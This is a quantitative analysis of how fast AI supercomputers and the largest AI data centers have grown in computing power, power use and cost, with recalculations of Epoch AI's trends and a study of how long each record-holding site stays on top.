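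Part of the gap also comes from how performance is measured. Government laboratories pay for 64-bit performance, which much of their scientific work needs, but a 16-bit ranking barely reflects it. However, this can't explain why the number of chips in public systems hardly grew.

The shift to private ownership has made independent research harder. Academics can rent company systems, but they often can't afford more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time. The shift has also made growth harder to measure, since companies publish less than governments do. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest systems.

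### Power, cost and efficiency

Hardware cost and power both roughly doubled every year. The table gives the results for leading systems across all owners, ranked by 16-bit performance. Costs are in 2025 dollars.

| | Growth factor | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54x | 2.35–2.74 | 8.9 months |
| Power | 1.95x | 1.77–2.15 | 12.5 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.92x | 1.76–2.11 | 12.8 months |
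| Performance per watt | 1.34x | 1.25–1.43 | 28 months |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36x | 1.29–1.42 | 27 months |

Pilz and colleagues usually round these growth rates to 2.0x for power and 1.9x for cost. They give the doubling time for power as one year in some places and 13 months in others, and the unrounded value is in between.

Performance is power times performance per watt, so the growth factors for power and performance per watt should multiply to 2.54, the growth factor for performance. Their product is 2.61, which is close enough for separate regressions on incomplete data. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in performance came from using more power and 30% from better efficiency.

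Owners reported the power of only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used this formula:

power = maximum power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 covers the other computing hardware. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing hardware. For Colossus in 2025, the formula gives 700 W × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 MW, which Pilz and colleagues round to 300 MW, but they list 280 MW on the dataset's web page.

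The assumed PUE fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, which improves efficiency by less than 2% a year, so nearly all of the 34% annual improvement came from better chips. But this result is partly built into the method, because the formula uses the same factor of 2.03 for every chip and year. Most of the power figures come from the same chip counts as the performance figures, so the power trend is not independent evidence of growth. The formula seems to work reasonably well, since reported and calculated power have a correlation of 0.97 for systems with both.

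The cost estimates are less reliable. Where no price was available, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, by 1.23 for the network between them, and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. They expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of about three of the true cost. If the error were the same every year, it would not affect the growth rate. But the reported prices come mostly from public projects, which often get large discounts, and the share of company systems rose over time. This probably makes cost growth look faster than it was.

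Companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much per chip as US national laboratories, according to another of their figures. In the extreme case where every early system was bought at a laboratory price and every late one at a commercial price, this bias would raise the annual growth factor by 7–12%. Cost growth at constant prices would then be 1.7x to 1.8x a year instead of 1.9x. The real bias is probably smaller, since many early systems already belonged to companies.

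### Comparison with the Top500

Traditional supercomputers grew much more slowly. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, studied the Top500 list from its start in 1993 and found that performance on the LINPACK test doubled every 1.87 years on average, which is growth of 1.45x a year (2^(1/1.87)). Pilz and colleagues use 1.45x as the growth rate of the list's leading machine from 1994 to 2023. (One of their footnotes says 2.35x, but the formula next to it gives 1.45x.) Benhari and colleagues plot both the leading machine and the average of the list, and do not make clear which one the 1.87 years refers to.

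Over six years, growth of 1.45x a year multiplies performance by 9, while 2.5x a year multiplies it by 244.

Using only recent years makes the gap slightly larger. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin et al., 2025) found that growth slowed in 2013 and has since matched Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.41x a year. Leading machines improved at a similar rate of 1.39x a year, from Fugaku's 4.42 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020 to Frontier's 1.19 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2023. Some of the slowdown may come from the absence of cloud companies' machines from the list.

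Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why AI supercomputers grew faster than Top500 machines. AI chips improved faster than ordinary processors, and companies increased their spending faster than governments did. Data on energy efficiency suggest that spending mattered more. The most efficient Top500 machine went from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023. That is 1.31x a year, almost the same as the 1.34x for AI supercomputers. If the largest Top500 machines improved at a similar rate, their power use must have grown by only about 1.1x a year, compared with 2.0x for AI supercomputers.

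This comparison is rough because one figure is for measured 64-bit performance and the other for advertised 16-bit performance, and because the most efficient machine on the list is often not one of the largest.

### How reliable the growth rates are

Changes in the dataset's coverage over time distort the estimated growth rate. Low coverage alone doesn't, because a dataset that always contains 15% of the total will grow as fast as the total. The data for China show how large the distortion can be. Pilz and colleagues compared the Chinese systems they found with estimates of China's total 16-bit performance by IDC, a market research firm.

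| | Dataset (FLOP/s) | IDC (FLOP/s) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 7.50 × 10¹⁹ | 14% |
| 2023 | 4.18 × 10¹⁹ | 4.17 × 10²⁰ | 10% |
| 2024 | 1.46 × 10²⁰ | 7.25 × 10²⁰ | 20% |

From 2020 to 2023, the Chinese total grew by 1.6x a year in the dataset and by 1.8x a year in IDC's estimates. With 2024 included, the dataset's rate rises to 1.9x and IDC's stays at 1.8x. So changes in coverage can shift a growth rate by 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction, about as much as the confidence interval for the main result.

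Coverage should be better for the world's largest systems, since they attract more attention, but Pilz and colleagues could match only about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a system in their data. They acknowledge these gaps and use several outside sources to estimate them, but their confidence intervals for growth don't account for them. The 2.5x growth estimate could be too low, if companies became more secretive over time, or too high, if the search missed large company systems from 2019 and 2020.

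Late starting dates matter less, because if every system appears in the data two months after it started, the line moves two months to the right and its slope stays the same.

The choice of start year is a more serious problem because some systems from 2017 and 2018 were unusually large. Epoch AI says that the researchers fixed the 2019 cutoff before collecting data, so they did not pick the year that gave the fastest growth. It also acknowledges that including the earlier systems would probably lower the growth rate, especially for the first half of the period. Growth in the number of chips would be affected too, because Tianhe-2, a Chinese system from 2013, had 48,000 AI chips, far more than Summit.

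The researchers' defense is that the early machines served traditional science and are a poor guide to current trends. This is only partly convincing, since OceanLight and Frontier were also built for science and both are in the regression. The company trend mostly avoids this problem because it excludes government machines. 2.7x is therefore a better starting point than 2.5x for private systems.

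Number precision also affects the company trend. Using each system's best performance at 32, 16 or 8 bits instead of its 16-bit performance raises company growth from 2.7x to 3.0x a year (90% interval 2.8x to 3.3x). The size of this increase makes sense because leading chips were fastest at 16 bits in 2019, but by 2025 they were twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. One extra doubling over 6.2 years multiplies annual growth by 1.12, and 2.69 × 1.12 = 3.0.

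For all owners combined, the change makes almost no difference (2.55x instead of 2.54x). This may be because ranking by best precision includes some older machines with no 16-bit figure, which raises the early part of the line.

Pilz and colleagues also prefer 16-bit performance because they don't want their forecasts to assume that developers will keep moving to lower precision. The 2.7x rate for companies is the right one for comparing hardware at a fixed precision. The 3.0x rate is better for estimating how much more computing power companies could put into training, if they did switch to 8 bits. Extending that rate into later years would require evidence of another such switch.

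Copying a wrong starting value can cause a larger error than any of these choices. With the misprinted footnote value for Summit, which is ten times too high, estimated growth from Summit to Colossus would be 1.3x a year instead of 1.9x. The misprint does not seem to have affected the published trends, because the paper's table of leading systems has the correct value and Summit is too old to be in the regression.

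## Estimating how fast the record has risen since 2024

In June 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the largest single data center had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This is faster than any of the fixed-precision trends for 2019 to early 2025. The estimate uses very few data points, so it is easy to recalculate, but one early or late site can shift it noticeably.

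### Fitting a line to nine records

Cottier ranked the sites by peak 8-bit performance and kept only the dates on which the record rose. The table lists the nine record points he published. The last column gives the value of the fitted line on each date.

| Date | Years after 11 August 2024 | H100-equivalents | ln (H100-equivalents ÷ 100,000) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | 0 | 80,000 | −0.22 | 93,000 |
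| 2 September 2024 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | 0.52 | 200,000 | 0.69 | 173,000 |
| 23 June 2025 | 0.87 | 300,000 | 1.10 | 260,000 |
| 14 October 2025 | 1.17 | 370,000 | 1.31 | 375,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | 1.37 | 470,000 | 1.55 | 471,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | 1.55 | 490,000 | 1.59 | 584,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | 1.61 | 690,000 | 1.93 | 631,000 |
| 28 May 2026 | 1.79 | 760,000 | 2.03 | 782,000 |

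The line has the same form as before, ln S = a + b × t. To find the slope b, take each point's distance from the average date (0.99 years) and from the average logarithm (1.11). Multiply the two distances for each point and add up the products, which gives 4.266. Then divide by the sum of the squared distances in time, which is 3.599:

b = 4.266 ÷ 3.599 = 1.185

The growth factor is e^1.185 = 3.27, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.185 = 7.0 months.

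Cottier mentions ten past observations in his text, but his table has only nine, which the calculation above uses. The resulting line rises from 93,000 H100-equivalents to 810,000 on 8 June 2026. The published line has the same two values, so a tenth point, if there was one, made almost no difference.

The first point affects the estimate more. It is for Google's Papillion site, but it is dated to when the first chips started running at Colossus, which is when the analysis begins. Papillion may have reached 80,000 H100-equivalents earlier, in which case the true growth rate is lower. Leaving this point out lowers the estimate to 3.1x a year. A calculation from only two points is even more sensitive to the starting point. Growth from Papillion's 80,000 to the 760,000 of May 2026 is 3.5x a year, but starting three weeks later with Colossus's 100,000 gives 3.2x.

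The usual standard error of the slope gives a 90% interval of 2.9x to 3.7x. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats the points as independent and the dates as exact. Each record must be higher than the last, which keeps the series close to a rising line even if the individual estimates are poor.

### Simulating errors in sizes and dates

Cottier therefore tested how much errors in the data could change the result. In each of 1,000 simulations, he randomly shifted the sizes and dates of all sites, identified the record holders again and fitted a new line. He assumed that 80% of errors would be within a factor of 1.3 in size and three months in date for record holders, and within a factor of 1.5 and six months for other sites, because less is public about those and Epoch AI has researched them less. The growth factor was 2.3x at the 5th percentile of the simulations and 5.1x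 at the 95th, which correspond to doubling times of ten and five months.

A rough calculation by hand gives a similar but narrower range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a factor of 1.3 at 80% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.20 in natural logs. An error of three months at 80% in the dates corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.3 months, and the record grows by about 0.23 in natural logs over that time. The combined standard deviation is 0.31. If the same nine sites held the record every time, errors of that size would put 90% of the slopes between 2.5x and 4.3x. The simulated range is probably wider because the record holders can change. A random shift can make a site that was never first large or early enough to take the record, and some of the actual record holders then drop out of the series.

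Cottier calls his result an illustrative range and says that it is not a true confidence interval. There are good reasons for this caution:

- The size of the errors is the researchers' judgment. They did not measure it on a sample of sites with known values.
- The published estimates already contain errors, and the simulations add new ones on top, which exaggerates the spread.
- Picking the largest site from many randomly shifted estimates favors sites that happen to be shifted upward. As more sites crowd near the top, this can raise the later records more than the early ones.
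- No simulation can add a site that is missing from the data. Cottier thinks at least one record point is probably missing, and a large site outside the United States would be the easiest to overlook.

The assumed errors may also be too large. The nine points have a standard deviation of about 13% around the line, while errors of the assumed size would produce about 36%. Some of the difference comes from looking only at records, so the low scatter doesn't prove the estimates are good. Still, growth near 2.3x or 5.1x a year looks less likely than it would based on the simulations alone.

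Errors shared by all sites, such as a constant bias in Epoch AI's cooling model, would again leave the growth rate unchanged.

### The record for power

The record for electrical power has risen more slowly. In September 2026, Axel Campos and Cottier reported for Epoch AI that the largest site's IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2^(12/10) = 2.3x a year, compared with the 2.0x that Pilz and colleagues found for leading systems before 2025.

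The two records together imply an improvement in computing power per watt:

3.27 ÷ 2.30 = 1.42

So each watt delivered about 1.4x more computing every year. On a logarithmic scale, 70% of the growth in the computing record came from more power and 30% from better efficiency, the same split as in the 2019–2025 data. A doubling time of "ten months" could mean 9.5 to 10.5 months, so rounding alone puts the yearly gain in computing per watt anywhere from 1.36x to 1.48x.

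The larger uncertainty is that different sites can hold the two records, as New Carlisle and Colossus 2 did in early November 2026. The ratio of the two growth rates therefore doesn't measure any one site's efficiency.

Comparing two sites gives a lower figure for the yearly improvement in computing power per megawatt. With 700 W per chip and the overhead factor of 2.03, the first Colossus's H100s provide about 700 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 had 1,184 in November 2026, 26 months after Colossus took the record, which is an improvement of 1.26x a year. Company-wide growth at OpenAI gives a figure in between. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew about 4x a year, which implies 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33x. This almost exactly matches the 1.34x from Pilz and colleagues. For converting a power trend into a computing trend,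 1.3x to 1.4x a year is a reasonable assumption, though 1.4x is toward the high end.

Confusing the two records causes a large error within a few years. Over three years, growth of 3.27x a year multiplies the starting value by 35, while growth of 2.3x a year multiplies it by 12. Someone who hears that "the largest data center doubles every ten months" and applies that rate to computing power would by then underestimate it by a factor of almost three.

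### Why 3.3x and 2.7x need not conflict

From 2019 to early 2025, the comparable rate, for leading company systems, was 2.7x a year. If we treat the simulated range as a rough measure of error, the slopes for 2.7x and 3.3x differ by less than one standard error. The two rates also measure different things over different periods.

The most important difference is probably the starting date. Cottier begins in August 2024 because the AI investment boom began to produce finished data centers then, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT. His series contains only boom years, while the older one also includes 2019 to 2022, when few companies were building for AI on this scale. A series limited to boom years should show faster growth, so the 3.3x rate gives little reason to assume that the pace has permanently increased.

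Cottier also follows a single record, while the 2.7x comes from every company system that entered the top ten. A record is more erratic, because one project can make it jump or leave it flat for months. Summit's early lead made the older record rise more slowly than the typical top-ten entrant, but a record can also rise faster. Pilz and colleagues list a Meta system with about 24,600 H100s as the leader in mid-2024. If the new series started there instead of at Papillion, growth up to May 2026 would be about 5.6x a year. Most of that increase would come from a difference in coverage, since the older dataset has no Google system of Papillion's size then.

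Differences in number precision do not explain the faster growth since 2024, although Cottier uses 8-bit performance and the 2.7x is based on 16-bit performance. The older rate for companies rises to 3.0x when measured at the best available precision, because chips gained fast 8-bit circuits, but leading chips already had these circuits by August 2024. The H100 and the GB200 both run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so measuring the recent record at 16 bits would give almost the same growth rate. Precision still matters when joining the two series into one.

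The newer data also count whole sites, so if owners increasingly divide their sites among several users, the largest system available for one training run has grown more slowly than the record.

### The world's total and quarterly chip sales

The record could rise because the industry is buying more chips or because companies are concentrating more of them in one place. Data on chip sales help distinguish these causes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown by 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of that total. Epoch AI's regression uses the number of H100-equivalents sold each quarter, not total capacity. Sales add to the total, so the two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time.

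*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, found in October 2026 that the computing power sold per quarter had grown by only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that it grew roughly 6x in 2023 because ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia's sales alone followed the same pattern. The table adds up the estimates for all its AI chips in the third quarter of each year.

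| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold by Nvidia | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6x |
| 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4x |
| 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9x |

The growth rate for AI chips depends heavily on the starting date. These sales grew by 3.2x a year from 2022 to 2025, but by 2.6x a year from 2023 to 2025. Going back further also lowers the rate, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total installed computing power has grown by 2.3x a year since 2019.

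When sales growth slows, the total sold keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose sales grew 6x a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5x a year after that. If F is the annual rate of sales at the start of 2024, the chips sold before then total F ÷ ln 6 = 0.56F. Sales during 2024 add F × (2.5 − 1) ÷ ln 2.5 = 1.64F, so the total grows by 3.9x that year. The same calculation gives 2.9x for 2025 and 2.6x for 2026. The 2024 figure is too high because the surge in sales lasted only about a year and older chips made up more of the stock than this calculation assumes.

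Even so, the later figures match Epoch AI's separate estimates. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives growth of 2.6x over one year in a result published in November 2026. For now, 2.6x is therefore a better estimate of total capacity growth than 3.3x.

It is less clear whether sales are still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. Nvidia had not yet reported any revenue from Rubin for the quarter ending in July 2026. Changes in chip generation generally make quarterly figures jumpy. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, partly because it switched to more powerful chips.

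The sales data also give a rough estimate of the record holder's share of the world's computing power. Chip makers sold about 3.6 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024. If chips go into service three months after they are sold, that was the stock in use at the end of September 2024, when the record was 100,000, or 2.8% of the stock. At the end of March 2026, the stock was 20.2 million and the record was 690,000, or 3.4%. This small increase is well within the error of the site estimates, so the record seems to have risen mainly because the whole industry grew.

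This also means the record can't grow faster than the world's total capacity forever. If total capacity grows by 2.6x a year and the record by 3.3x, the largest site's share has to rise by a quarter every year. The share is so small that this could continue for several years, but owners would need to concentrate their chips more than they have so far.

All these rates measure growth in operations per second, which is useful for questions about training but a poorer guide to how many users a company can serve. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips. That capacity grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power did over the same year.

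### Checking the line against Colossus 2

Cottier's data end in May 2026, so his trend line can be checked against later sites. On 27 November 2026, the line reaches about 1.42 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, only 4% more.

The agreement is only weak evidence for a precise growth rate. Until that same day, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.112 million, which is 21% below the line. Both the old and new estimates are inside the 90% prediction band, which runs from about 1.06 to 1.9 million on that date. Any growth rate between roughly 2.6x and 4.1x a year since August 2025 would also have produced a value inside the band. The check rules out a sharp slowdown or acceleration, but it can't distinguish growth of 3.3x a year from 2.7x.

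The date of the comparison also matters, because the line rises every day while the record rises in steps. Colossus 2 was at 1.112 million in mid-June, when the line was at 830,000, so the site was a third above the line and at the upper edge of the band. By mid-September the line had risen to that figure. The line will reach 1.475 million around 10 December, and the record will fall below it again if no site grows larger by then. The fairest test compares a new record with the line on the day the site reached that size, because the line was fitted to such days.

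The date when the latest chips added at Colossus 2 began running is unknown. Adding the site as two new records, one in mid-June and one on 27 November, raises the fitted growth rate from 3.3x to 3.4x a year. Removing the May 2026 record of Meta's Prometheus, which Epoch AI has since revised downward, barely changes the rate. If the added chips at Colossus 2 were already running on 1 September, the rate would be 3.6x.

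## Measuring how long the largest system stays on top

Growth of 3.3x a year could come from one site that keeps expanding or from a dozen that overtake each other. In the record Epoch AI published in June 2026, the largest AI data center typically stayed on top for 66 days. Epoch AI has since revised some of its size estimates, and the typical period is now closer to four months. Leads clearly larger than the estimation errors have lasted even longer.

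### Counting the days

Calculating time on top takes four steps:

1. List all systems, with the date and size of each expansion.
2. Go through the dates in order and keep each one on which the record rises.
3. Merge successive records by the same system.
4. Count the days from the date a system takes the lead until another system passes it.

The table shows these steps applied to the June record. Colossus 1 is Epoch AI's name for the original Colossus. The fourth column gives the new leader's size divided by the size of the site it passed.

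| Took the lead | Site | H100-equivalents | Ratio to previous leader | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | | 22 |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1.25 | 294 |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.50 | 113 |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 1.23 | 70 |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.27 | 66 |
| 27 February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 | 1.04 | 24 |
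| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 1.41 | 66 |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.10 | unfinished |

The median of the seven finished periods is 66 days and the mean is 94. Colossus 1 set two records in a row, the second when it reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025. Skipping the third step would split its 294 days into periods of 168 and 126 days and count a change of leader that never happened. Merging records by owner instead of by site would not change these figures, because no owner has yet passed one of its own sites with another.

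Papillion's 22 days in the first row count only from the start of the analysis, so the site may have led for much longer. The lead in the last row had only just begun, so counting it as finished would make leads look shorter than they are.

The median is also a poor guide to how long the leader on a randomly chosen day stays on top. Colossus 1 held the record for 45% of the 655 days, so a random day is much more likely to fall in its long lead than in one of the short ones. The average length of the lead that a random day falls in is the sum of the squared lead lengths divided by the total number of days, which comes to 174 days. This is the figure to use for estimating how long today's leader will have led by the time it loses the record, while the median or mean is better for estimating how often the record changes hands.

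A leader can also shrink. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, when xAI removed some of its chillers, and recovered in November. It had already lost the record by then. If a current leader shrinks, its rivals only have to exceed its present size, so the second step would need to use that size instead of the old peak.

### How Colossus 2 took the lead

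Prometheus has since lost both of its leads. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, puts the site at 419,000 H100-equivalents from January until the end of August 2026. New Carlisle was larger throughout. Meta houses part of Prometheus in weatherproof tents, and a satellite image from May showed that the first group was structurally complete. But the power plant next to them was still under construction, and infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat from only four of the six tents.

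Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an earlier, similar correction. In April, the researchers cut the site's planned size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents because an industry expert told them they had included buildings not meant for AI.

If Prometheus is excluded, New Carlisle's two leads in 2026 and the one that began in December 2025 become a single continuous lead. Fairwater Atlanta was the next site to pass it, on 14 June 2026, when it opened its second pair of buildings and reached 769,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Colossus 2 reached 1,112,000 a day later.

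| Site | Took the lead | Lost the lead | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | 11 August 2024 | 2 September 2024 | 22 |
| Colossus 1 | 2 September 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 294 |
| New Carlisle | 23 June 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 113 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 14 October 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 70 |
| New Carlisle | 23 December 2025 | 14 June 2026 | 173 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 14 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 1 |
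| Colossus 2 | 15 June 2026 | | 173 by 5 December |

The record now changes hands four times, instead of seven, up to the end of May. The median of the six finished periods is 92 days. Including Colossus 2 as "at least 173 days" raises the median to 113 days. That figure will stay the same however long the lead lasts, whereas a mean would depend on the final length.

The date of 15 June for Colossus 2 taking the lead is an inference. In April, it had 556,000 H100-equivalents, too few to lead. SpaceX's stock market filing then described an expansion of at least 220,000 Nvidia GB300 processors and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI concluded that these processors were running by mid-June because the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generators for about 900 MW. Nobody outside the company observed the chips. In January, the site's cooling had been ready before its chips.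 If that happened again and the new chips started three months later than inferred, Fairwater Atlanta led for 93 days instead of one.

Colossus 2 almost certainly still leads. Stargate Abilene is second in Epoch AI's end-of-November ranking, and none of the sites that opened or expanded in the first days of December comes close. The estimate for Abilene may even be too high, because it assumes that the last two of the site's eight buildings opened on 1 November. Epoch AI chose that date because earlier buildings took about seven months from a similar stage. In September, Oracle said it had delivered the other six. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates their computing power at 764,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 1.9 times as much.

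### Which changes survive the errors

Size estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1.3 and dates by three months, which is more than many of the differences in these tables. The natural log of each size estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the log of the ratio of two independent estimates has a standard deviation √2 times that, or about 0.29. Dividing the log of the estimated ratio by 0.29 and looking up the result in a normal distribution gives the chance that the new leader was larger than the old one.

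| Estimated ratio | Example | Chance that the new leader was larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Prometheus, February 2026 | 56% |
| 1.10 | Prometheus, May 2026 | 63% |
| 1.25 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 78% |
| 1.41 | New Carlisle, March 2026 | 88% |
| 1.50 | New Carlisle, June 2025 | 92% |

Prometheus's first lead had only a slightly better than 50% chance of holding, and unsurprisingly it did not. The table understates the chance for Colossus 1, because its owner disclosed the number of chips.

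Date errors matter even more for short periods. If a period's start and end can each be off by three months, the typical error in its length is 91 × √2, or about 129 days. That is longer than five of the seven finished periods in the June table, and also longer than New Carlisle's first lead of 113 days. Only Colossus 1's lead, at 294 days, is well above it.

New Carlisle's first lead is an example of how an uncertain start date can distort these measurements. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first 300,000 H100-equivalents to 23 June 2025 because the roofs of seven buildings had been complete for more than five months. The first direct confirmation came on 17 October, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. If New Carlisle didn't reach 300,000 H100-equivalents until after Fairwater Atlanta opened on 14 October,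 it never held its 113-day lead, and Colossus 1 stayed on top for more than a year.

One way to deal with this is to count a change of leader only when a new site is more than 1.3 times as large as the current leader. The current leader's size includes any expansions it has made in the meantime.

| Site | Took a clear lead | Days until the next clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion | 11 August 2024 | 190 |
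| Colossus 1 | 17 February 2025 | 126 |
| New Carlisle | 23 June 2025 | 357 |
| Colossus 2 | 15 June 2026 | 173 by 5 December |

Only three changes of leader remain, and the periods between them range from four months to almost a year. The same three remain if the threshold is 1.45, the typical uncertainty in the ratio of two sites. Only Fairwater Atlanta narrowly misses the threshold of 1.3. The current estimate for it in October 2025 is 388,000, which is 1.29 times New Carlisle's 300,000, and a slightly lower threshold would give it a lead of 160 days.

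The stricter rule is also flawed because it keeps Papillion in first place until February 2025, although Colossus 1 was probably larger from September 2024. It is better to treat the leader in such periods as uncertain than to assume the old one was still ahead. For most purposes, "a few months, with a wide range" is as precise as the data allow, and any figure in days should include the date of the dataset.

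### What decides how long a lead lasts

Suppose a system is r times as large as the trend on the day it opens, and the trend grows by a factor of g a year. The trend starts at S ÷ r, where S is the size of the system, and reaches S after t years, when gᵗ = r. Taking logarithms gives:

t = ln r ÷ ln g

If growth is 3.3x a year and a system is twice as large as the trend, t = 0.693 ÷ 1.194 = 0.58 years, or about seven months. The table gives the result in days for other cases.

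| Size relative to the trend | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 38 | 29 |
| 1.3 times | 105 | 80 |
| 2 times | 276 | 212 |
| 5 times | 641 | 492 |

The time a system stays on top grows with the logarithm of its size, so making it much larger adds only a little time. If the trend grows 3.3x a year, a system five times the trend costs 2.5 times as much as one twice the trend, using the same kind of hardware, and stays on top about nine months longer.

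The formula gives the date when the trend catches up with the largest system, but a real site may catch up on a different date. Colossus 2 was 1.34 times as large as the trend in mid-June, so the formula gives 90 days for the trend to catch up, but no real site had done so by mid-September. Stargate Abilene got close in November but was still smaller, and Epoch AI's later revision widened the gap.

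The mean time on top over many changes depends on step size in the same way. The June record rose from 80,000 to 760,000 in seven changes, so a typical change multiplied it by 1.38, the seventh root of 9.5. With growth of 3.3x a year, a step of that size takes ln 1.38 ÷ ln 3.3 = 0.27 years, or 98 days, close to the mean of 94. With growth of 2.5x a year, it would take 128 days.

The number of companies competing affects both how much larger each new record is and how long it lasts. Suppose several companies each open a new largest site once a year, at evenly spaced times, and the record grows 3.3x a year. With two companies, each new site is 1.8 times as large as the previous record holder and leads for six months. With four, each is 1.35 times as large and leads for three months. A single company would never lose the record. So leads can get shorter because more companies are competing,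 even if the growth rate stays the same. Since 2024, four owners have held the record by the revised estimates: Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

The leading site stays on top longer when it expands. Had Colossus 1 stayed at 100,000 H100-equivalents, a Microsoft site known as Project Osmium would have passed it on 1 March 2025, with 150,000. Doubling the system extended its time on top from 180 days to 294. xAI says on its website, in *Our gigafactory*, that the doubling took 92 days, while Epoch AI's dates for the two stages are 168 days apart. The discrepancy doesn't affect the time on top, since the site led both before and after the doubling. New Carlisle also stayed on top longer because it expanded, in March 2026. Without that expansion, Colossus 2 would have passed it on 6 April, after 104 days. Instead, New Carlisle led for 173 days, until Fairwater Atlanta briefly retook the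 lead.

A site can also regain the record by expanding. New Carlisle lost it in October 2025 and regained it ten weeks later by opening four more buildings. An owner that builds in many stages can therefore have several short leads, while one that opens everything at once is more likely to have a single long one.

Steady growth can still produce an unusually long lead. Suppose companies open a site exactly on the trend every two months, so that each is 1.22 times as large as the last. Then one company opens a site twice as large as the trend predicts. The sites that open two, four and six months later are too small to pass it, so the record stays flat until the eighth month and then returns to the trend, even though the trend never slowed. In June, Epoch AI expected a similar pattern for Colossus 2, with no meaningfully larger site before the second half of 2027 and a return to the trend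 after that.

Even Colossus 1's 294-day lead could easily be due to chance. If the largest system changed at random times, 94 days apart on average, about 4% of leads would last longer than 294 days. The chance that at least one of seven leads would last that long is 1 − 0.957⁷, or roughly one in four.

### Earlier leaders and the Top500

The largest system stayed on top longer before 2024. The dataset by Pilz and colleagues lists the largest known AI supercomputer at the middle of each year, which is enough to put limits on how long each one led.

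| System | Largest in | Possible time on top | Ratio to previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2019 and 2020 | at least 18 months | |
| Sunway OceanLight | 2021 | less than 2 years | 1.7 |
| Frontier | 2022 and 2023 | 1 to 2 years | 2.4 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | 2024 | less than 14 months | 1.7 |
| Colossus | March 2025 | 294 days | 4.1 |

The last ratio is for Colossus at 100,000 chips, its size when it took the lead. Meta's lead is doubtful because the older dataset omits Papillion, which may already have been larger in mid-2024.

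The formula explains most of the difference. From Summit to Meta's cluster, the record grew about 1.5x a year, and each new leader was around twice as large as the one before. The formula therefore gives a lead of ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5, or about 1.7 years. The recent record grows more than twice as fast and in smaller steps, and both shorten the leads.

On the Top500 list, the leading machine usually keeps its place for about two years.

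| System | First list at number one | Lists in a row | Months on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2018 | 4 | 24 |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 4 | 23 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 5 | 30 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 3 | 19 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2 | 5 so far |

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both Frontier and El Capitan. HPE (2025) counted eight lists in a row with one of its machines in first place, which matches the table's five for Frontier and three for El Capitan. LineShine, at a national supercomputing center in Shenzhen, ended that streak in June 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November.

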